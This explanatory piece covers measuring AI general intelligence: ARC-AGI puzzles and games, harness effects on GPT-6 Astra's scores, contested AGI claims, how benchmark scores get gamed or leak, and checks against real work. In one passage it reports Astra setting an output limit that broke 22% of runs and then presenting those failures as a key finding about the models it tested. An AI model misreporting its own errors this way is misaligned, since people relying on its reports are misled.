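The formal definition covers a range of tasks, with a level of skill to reach on each. For each task, it divides the difficulty of generalising by the sum of what the system knew about the task at the start and what it learned from experience. The difficulty of generalising is how far the task goes beyond what the system could have picked up from its practice. The system's intelligence is the average of these ratios over all the tasks, with more valuable tasks counting for more. Chollet expressed these quantities in terms of the shortest programs that solve a task, so nobody can calculate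 them exactly. Legg and Hutter's definition can't be calculated exactly either, but it counts only the reward an agent collects, with no deduction for knowledge its designers had built in.

The ARC-AGI tests are a rough measure of learning. Everyone who takes them gets the same few examples, which limits experience. The puzzles also require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that solid objects don't pass through one another. This is supposed to keep differences in prior knowledge small, but it doesn't work if a developer has trained a model on huge numbers of similar puzzles.

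### One puzzle, step by step

Here is an invented puzzle in the style of ARC-AGI-1. The digits stand for colours, and 0 is an empty square.

```
          Example 1     Example 2     Test

Input     2 0 0         0 0 0         6 0 8
          0 0 0         0 4 0         0 0 0
          0 0 0         0 0 5         0 0 3

Output    0 0 0         0 0 0           ?
          0 0 0         0 0 0
          2 0 0         0 4 5
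```

In example 1, a coloured square goes from the top row to the bottom. The rule could be to move everything down two rows, to turn the grid upside down, or to let the squares fall to the floor. In example 2, the 4 moves down only one row, so the rule isn't to move everything down two. Turning the grid upside down would have put the 5 at the top, so the remaining possibility is that the squares fall to the floor.

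In the test grid, the 6 falls to the bottom left and the 8 falls towards the 3. Neither example shows what happens when two squares meet, but somebody who thinks of them as solid objects will leave the 8 resting on the 3. The solver has to produce the whole grid, which is an empty top row, then 0 0 8, then 6 0 3. Real puzzles have up to 30 rows and columns and ten colours. Remembering that squares fell in this puzzle doesn't help with the next one if the rule there is to complete a symmetrical pattern.

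### ARC-AGI-1 and the o3 result

People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which also gives a history of the series. In the first public competition, in 2020, 913 teams took part and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles. The winning program searched through combinations of operations that its author had written by hand, and it had no general learning ability.

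Language models did worse. They took four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to a statement by Chollet that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) reposted. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet called this a "genuine breakthrough" and said brute force alone could not explain it.

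The breakthrough was expensive. Willison noted that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. If cost rose in proportion to computing, the other setting cost nearly $2,900 a puzzle. A later estimate in Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*, based on the price of a different OpenAI model, put the cheaper setting at about $200 a puzzle, which would make the other about $34,000. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, the researcher Toby Ord pointed out that o3 had made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle to get its best score.

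OpenAI had trained the December version of o3 on the public training puzzles. The Decoder reported that the version OpenAI later released scored 41% with low compute and 53% with medium. The released model also used less compute than the December version, so we can't attribute the whole drop to training on the puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-2 and signs of practice

In March 2025 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which kept the coloured grids but required several steps of reasoning or several rules at once. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle, ten times as long as before. The average participant scored roughly 53% or less; the official human score of 100%, as explained earlier, is not an average. The first AI scores ranged from 0% for GPT-4.5 to an estimated 4% for o3.

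The best entry in that year's competition solved 24%, at $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). A team from NVIDIA trained a small model on practice puzzles, then let it continue training on each new puzzle's examples during the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the winning score was 91.25% and four teams had passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries as methods designed specifically for the contest, running on tight computing budgets. So a narrow system can do very well on ARC-AGI-2.

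General-purpose models may have had some of the same preparation. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of digits without mentioning ARC-AGI or which colour each digit stood for. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those digits. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model's training data must have contained a good deal of ARC-AGI material.

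ARC Prize thinks that leading models had become familiar with the whole type of puzzle, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can ask a model to write new puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. The private puzzles resembled the public ones, so a model with that much practice would need to work out very little during the test. The colours are good evidence that Gemini's training data included material about ARC-AGI, but much weaker evidence that it had practised on this scale, because it could have learned them from online discussion of the puzzles, which goes back to 2019.

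### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

For the third version, released in March 2026, ARC Prize set up a small game studio. In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, so has to find out by trying things, and must combine what they learned in the early levels to get through the later ones.

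ARC Prize also made a smaller share of the tasks public for developers to practise on. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, but ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

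Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. To score an AI on a level, ARC Prize compares the number of moves it made with the number made by the upper median player among those who finished the level:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human moves}}{\text{AI moves}}\right)^2$$

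If the person needed 10 moves, an AI that needs 20 gets 25% and one that needs 100 gets 1%. A level it doesn't finish earns nothing, and later levels count for more. (The formula allows a small bonus for beating the human number, but no total can exceed 100%.)

The average person would not score 100% under these rules. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but the scoring rules make a low figure likely, because people who give up get nothing for the remaining levels and squaring penalises anyone slower than the upper median.

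When ARC-AGI-3 came out, four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The next generation did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

In July 2026 OpenAI attributed part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the private games, 7.8%, to ARC Prize's testing software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from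 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. ARC Prize replied that it gives every model the same setup to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways and published the results in September. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter kept its private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. These are ARC Prize's results on 55 private games, at each setting for how much the model reasons:

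| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning mattered a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. In the Standard harness, though, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model with private reasoning switched off reasons in the visible text, where it can save more of its reasoning.

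The 62.7% measures how well Astra plays when it has to keep its own notes, under the same conditions as every other company's model. It isn't the share of games Astra solved, since an AI that finished every level with 26% more moves than the human baseline would get about the same score. The 99.9% measures how well Astra plays with the memory features that OpenAI built for it.

The adapter is the fairer condition for a comparison with people, because the human testers, though they had no notepad, could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The adapter also contains no advice about the games, unlike a harness that researchers at Duke University built after studying three of the public games. With that harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

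The best run cost about $475 a game in the Standard harness and $342 with the adapter. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

Astra also needed less experience of the games than people did. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it made fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing less experience even after AI systems learned to finish the games. But only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them, whereas the human testers had about 20 minutes a game. Astra therefore used experience efficiently, but not computing. Chollet's definition is concerned with experience and makes no deduction for computing.

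The learning took place within a game. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model still remembers a game the following week, so a perfect score would not earn the model any of the AGI Score's ten points for long-term memory storage. *PotARCin*, a 2026 paper about ARC-AGI-1, draws the same distinction by using "skill acquisition" to mean working out a rule from a puzzle's examples, not learning that continues over time.

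### "The AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra's release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test.

News coverage nevertheless connected the announcements with ARC-AGI-3. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that OpenAI had declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. The headline goes too far, because the adapter only preserved what Astra had worked out itself. The article's criticism of the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is better, because Sol's 7.8% appeared beside the 99.9% but came from the other harness. In similarly bare harnesses, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

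OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that the model was the best the foundation had ever tested. But ARC Prize did not call it AGI. It had said when it released ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this in September. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and 55 short games are a small sample of those skills.

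The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed. These tests included Turing's imitation game, the Lovelace Test (a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain) and a list of ten varied tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The Society found evidence for several proposed components of general intelligence, but nobody had tested Astra directly on others. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

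The Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had generated the proof, and that Astra had formalised and checked it. Even if the proof is correct, it is not evidence that Astra could have found it.

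### Practice or a better learner?

Each version of the test could have fallen because developers prepared for it, or because AI systems had become better at learning. Scores on all three versions help to separate these explanations. ARC Prize's *Results* lists models released since Astra alongside older and smaller ones:

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
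| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (October) | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |

Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 got its 100% with the Provider Adapter.

The bottom four models are good at the puzzles and very bad at the games. If a high score on ARC-AGI-2 showed a general ability to learn unfamiliar rules, one would expect these models to do better at the games. The gap fits the view that developers raised their models' puzzle scores through practice. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, similarly found that existing methods did not generalise reliably from one version to the next. But the games also require exploration and remembering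 what has happened, which the puzzles don't, so a model could be good at inferring rules from examples and still fail at the games. The harness may also explain some of the low scores, as it partly explains GPT-5.6's.

There is also decent evidence of a real gain on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize says that language models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on it in March 2026, when the puzzles had been public for more than six years, so exposure to the puzzles was evidently not enough. Scores rose sharply only when models began to reason at length, and models of the same kind soon became useful for programming, which has little to do with coloured grids. The most likely explanation for the results on the two puzzle tests is that reasoning models were better at working out new rules, and that practice then pushed their scores higher than this ability alone would have.

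The case for a real gain is strongest for ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI had not seen the private games, which were deliberately unlike the public ones. Astra's saved notes briefly describe how a game's mechanisms work and which moves to make in what order, as one would expect if it had figured the game out. GPT-5.6 Sol had already shown signs of the same ability outside the test by beating a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after its training data ended.

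Preparation can still raise scores on the games. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system built for the contest. A large company could generate thousands of similar games and train a general-purpose model on them. ARC Prize considers this a form of overfitting and tries to keep it off the official leaderboard, but says it can do so only "to the extent possible", since it tests models through the companies' own servers. The best score rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in about six months, and models from Google and Anthropic passed 97% soon afterwards. Either a broad improvement in AI or a rush to prepare for a famous test could produce that pattern.

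Calculating Astra's intelligence by Chollet's definition requires knowing how much relevant practice it had before its first move. ARC Prize can count the moves but can't measure that earlier practice, because only OpenAI knows what was in the training data.

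## Protecting a test and spotting a gamed score

Outsiders rarely know what a company trained its model on, but they can make a test harder to prepare for and check the scores for signs of preparation. Besides the targeted, private and varied tasks described earlier, Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit the tasks and the results.

### Private items and how they leak

Keeping test items private stops developers from training a model on the answers. Burnell and colleagues also worry about a model learning strategies for particular items, because a system that can solve those items may not be able to reason about anything else. Privacy gives much less protection against this, since developers can still train the model on similar items.

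Private items are also expensive, so private tests can be very short. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a programming test with only ten tasks, which use private code licensed from real businesses. Eight combinations of model and harness attempted each task eight times, and the best, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. If it nearly always solves some tasks and hardly ever solves the others, a different ten tasks could easily have given 25% or 55%. More attempts at the same ten would not remove this uncertainty. Outsiders also can't read the code to check that the tasks are fair.

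A private test doesn't stay private for ever. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every question the examiner asks. The examiner can ask the company not to keep the questions but may have no way to check whether it has.

Scores also reveal information about the answers. Suppose a test has 100 true-or-false questions, and anyone can submit a list of answers and get back the exact score. A developer submits 100 guesses, then changes one answer and resubmits. The score rises if the new answer is right and falls if the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the developer can learn every answer in about 100 submissions without reading the questions.

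The leak is slower but continues when the examiner runs the model instead of accepting lists of answers. Suppose a developer tries 20 small changes to a model, none of which affects its ability. By luck, each change raises or lowers the model's score on the test questions by one point. The developer keeps the ten or so that raised the score, gaining about ten points in total. The developer may believe that the model has improved, but the gain would disappear on new questions.

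Examiners can limit the number of submissions, round the scores they report, or keep a second private set for one final test. All of these give developers less feedback, including feedback they could have used to make real improvements.

### The reusable holdout

In 2015 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, a way to evaluate many more submissions with the same private set. The examiner has a practice set, which developers can see, and a private set of similar items. If a model's scores on the two sets are close, the examiner reports only the practice score, which the developer already knows. If they are far apart, the examiner reports the private score with a small random error added.

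Here is how this works if "close" means within four points:

| Version (invented numbers) | Practice score | Private score | Examiner reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 69% | 70% |
| B | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| C | 88% | 73% | 74% |

(In the full method the four-point limit also varies slightly at random, so that developers can't work out exactly where it is.)

The developer learns from the reports on A and B only that the practice scores hold up on private items, which isn't enough to pick out changes that happen to suit the private set. The report on C shows that most of its apparent improvement was specific to the practice items. Each report of this kind reveals a little about the private set, so the examiner allows only a fixed number before writing new items.

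AI companies could use up that allowance quickly by training on the practice items, because nearly every version would then look like C. The method therefore needs either practice items that the companies agree not to train on or a new set for each round.

### New items and reworded ones

Writing new test items for every round removes the need to keep the old ones secret, but it costs money. *Self-Building Benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) uses language models to produce tests of real work automatically, because such tests are expensive to develop and update.

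Using a model to write new test questions shifts much of the work from writing to checking. The model also has to supply the right answers, so it may avoid questions it can't answer or get some answers wrong. A related model could make the same mistakes and be marked correct. New questions also need new human results. To put scores from the old and new versions on one scale, psychologists give both versions to the same people or keep a few items in both, though the reused items are the most likely to leak.

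Rewording old items takes less work than writing new ones. If a model has memorised that the answer to a sum about Janet's pens is 98, changing the number of pens will catch it. But a model that has learned a standard method for that type of sum will still get the new version right, whether or not it could handle an unfamiliar problem.

The most revealing changes keep the familiar wording but alter the answer. In the story of Sally and Anne described earlier, Sally could watch Anne move the marble, and would then look for it in the box. A model that has only memorised the usual answer will answer "basket". Changing only the names, or replacing the marble with a key, would be a much weaker test. Examiners have to make such changes carefully, because a few extra words can make a question harder for people too.

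### Formats, outside examiners and worn-out tests

Using several formats for each ability makes it harder to gain points from a trick that works in only one of them. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest. It will score about 70% on multiple-choice questions with four options, and 60% if it has to write the answers. A gap much wider than ten points suggests that the model is good at eliminating wrong options, although partial knowledge can have the same effect. Comparing the model's gap with the gap for people helps to separate these explanations. Each extra format needs its own items and human results, and a developer with enough money can train for all of them.

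An outside examiner can't prevent that training, but can stop a company from reporting only its best run or choosing a harness that inflates its score. The test itself may also have faults that its designers missed. In its latest reviews of AI benchmarks, announced in October 2026, Epoch AI verified one, judged three to be flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others. Audits take time and money, and an examiner who depends on a company for access has a reason not to offend it.

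Even a carefully built test loses its usefulness. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, hundreds of experts worked on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic job tasks, and the test probably cost millions of dollars. Shortly after GDPval's release, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it.

Retiring a task that has become too easy distorts the trend in average scores. If a model scores 100% on one task and 60% on ten others, its average is 64%. An examiner who removes the easy task lowers the average to 60%, although the model hasn't got any worse. To keep the trend meaningful, the examiner has to recalculate the older models' scores without that task too.

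### Describing the tasks instead of fixing the questions

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid some of these problems by describing tasks and letting graders choose the questions, so developers have no fixed set of answers to memorise.

The drawback is that two graders may disagree even if they are equally strict. Suppose a model gets 88% of planning questions right in the long run, and the pass mark is 90%. Two graders each write 20 questions of the same difficulty. Each grader has about a 56% chance of passing the model, so they will disagree about half the time. With 1,000 questions each, they would disagree only about 6% of the time, but few people would write 1,000 planning questions by hand.

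A grader who publishes the questions, the model's answers and the marks lets other people check the result. But once the questions are public, the next grader can't safely use them. Anyone who wants to follow progress over several years would do better with a large private set of questions, run by an outside body and released in parts.

### Checking a suspicious score

A large gap between scores on public and private items is one sign of gaming. In 2025, for example, o3's results on a public and a private puzzle test differed by 20 IQ points. Chance can also produce a gap. With 100 items in each set and scores of around 75%, the difference has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

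As in that case, the two sets may also differ in difficulty, which human results can reveal. Slay the Spire, a strategy game, came out nearly a decade ago, so AI models know a lot about it. To see whether this knowledge explained their success, Epoch AI's researchers also had them play the 2026 sequel, Slay the Spire 2. These are the shares of games won at the hardest setting:

| | Original | Sequel |
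|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |
| Top human players (estimates) | 85% | about 95% |

Astra did better on the game it knew less about, but the human results show that the sequel is easier. The top players' odds of winning (wins divided by losses) were about 3.4 times as high in the sequel as in the original, and Astra's were about 2.6 times as high. If Astra's odds had risen as much as the players', it would have won about 41% of its sequel games instead of 35%. Familiarity with the original may therefore have helped Astra a little, but it can't account for most of its success. The comparison is rough, because the human figures are estimates and the same things may not be hard for people and models.

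An examiner can detect a smaller effect by rewording questions, because each question is compared with its own reworded version. Suppose a model answers 100 questions before and after rewording. Fifteen answers change from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, so its score drops by ten points. If the rewording made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. The examiner should also reword some unpublished questions. If the model's score drops just as much on those, it is probably sensitive to wording in general and hasn't memorised the public questions.

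The examiner can also remove the image or passage that a question depends on, as with the film questions described earlier. Suppose a model gets 55% of four-option questions right without the pictures. Blind guessing would give 25%, so the model seems to know the answers to about 40% of the questions and to be guessing on the rest. The wording may give the answers away, or the model may have seen the questions in training. To find out which, the examiner can give people the same questions without the pictures. If they also score 55%, the wording gives the answers away, but if they score close to 25%, memorisation is more likely.

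A rise in one subtest while related ones stay flat is harder to interpret, because developers may have made a real improvement in one area. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports similar overall scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. But Astra scored 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

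One way to check whether such a difference is real is to test the same ability with tasks from another source. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, did this for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and also found it weak at software engineering, so the low software score is less likely to have come from a quirk of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index. If a model's score rose on one memory test but not on another test of the same kind of memory, targeted preparation would be a better explanation than a real improvement in memory.

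### Comparing scores with real work

A high score can pass all these checks and still be a poor guide to useful work. GPT-5, which has an AGI Score of 57%, completed only 1.7% of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, according to a reader's comment under Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026). A project counts as completed if people judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a professional's.

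Many of the projects involve skills the AGI Score doesn't cover, such as architecture and animation, and Hendrycks and colleagues never presented their score as a forecast of automation. The 1.7% therefore doesn't show that anyone inflated GPT-5's score, only that the 57% is a poor guide to whether the model can finish a paid job. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Opus 4.8 later completed 8.3% of the projects and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the test came out. The newer models also had stronger harnesses, which may account for some of the improvement.

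Epoch AI has also tested AI models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 its researchers gave six leading models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

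Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the standards that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for changes. The 65% also doesn't measure how close the models are to doing the job, since they may have met the easier standards first. In one experiment, Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean and simple one.

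The researchers had dropped another task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for two newer models that were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On hand-graded tasks from the staff's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

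None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so having a model grade a test to save money is risky.

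The 17-point difference comes from a small number of tasks at one organisation, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI prepared its model for benchmarks. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over the 11 tasks used in October would have a 95% margin of error of about 17 points. Chance alone could then only just explain the whole result.

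The ranking is different on GDPx, another test of professional work, where Kan and colleagues placed GPT-6.2 Astra first. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the best AI to be most valuable, whereas Epoch AI used whatever work its staff happened to do. Astra could be better than the other model at the work in GDPx but worse at the work in Epoch AI's test. A company choosing between the two models should try both on its own tasks, even if they tie on a general index.

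### Where Fable 5.2 is uneven

Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, gives a more personal account of the same model in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Mollick defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" there.

Fable was asked to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. It worked out how to control the keyboard and wrote six games at the first attempt. It also read public agendas from 201 local governments and planned a business that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick would have been impressed by the plan had it come from a team of business students, but he stopped the experiment before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

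The weaknesses were mostly in taste and judgement. Mollick asked Fable for a fun website recreating a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. Mollick and other AI systems found no major errors in the finished site. When Fable explained why a poem's rhythm mattered, its readings were confident but didn't take into account what Auden had written about the poem. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but didn't identify any of them itself.

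This is one person's experience, with no scoring system and no human competitor, and Mollick admits that some of the failures could reflect differences in taste or unclear instructions. But it is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that models do best on clearly defined tasks and worst on those that require judgement. An AGI Score wouldn't reveal much about this weakness, because metacognition isn't one of its ten abilities.

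Burnell and colleagues think cognitive tests help to explain a system's failures but don't replace tests on the work it will do, which are a better basis for deciding whether to use it. They acknowledge that researchers still have to establish how a weakness in each faculty affects practical tasks. Researchers could start by giving several models a metacognition test and then counting how many of its own mistakes each model catches while building a website.

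### Questions to ask about a new percentage

When a company or research group announces that a model has reached some percentage of AGI, these questions are worth asking in order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. Which definition and which version of the test did they use? New tasks, weights or pass marks can change the percentage without any change in the model.
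2. What did the model score on each ability? A total of 90% could belong to a system that forgets every conversation.
3. What software took the test, and with which tools? The same model can score far higher in a different harness.
4. Had the developers seen the items or practised on similar ones, and how many versions did they submit? Leaked answers, training for the format and repeated attempts can all raise a score without improving the ability.
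5. Who ran the test and marked the answers? A company that grades its own model can choose the best run and give itself the benefit of the doubt.
6. Which people did they compare the model with, and under what conditions? Beating the average adult is different from beating a graduate, and people may have had less time or fewer tools.
7. How much does the score vary between runs and between graders? A rise of three points means little if repeating the test can move the score by five.
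8. How does the model do on new questions and on real work? If its score drops sharply on questions nobody has published, or it can't finish ordinary jobs that need the same abilities, the percentage is a poor guide to what it can do.
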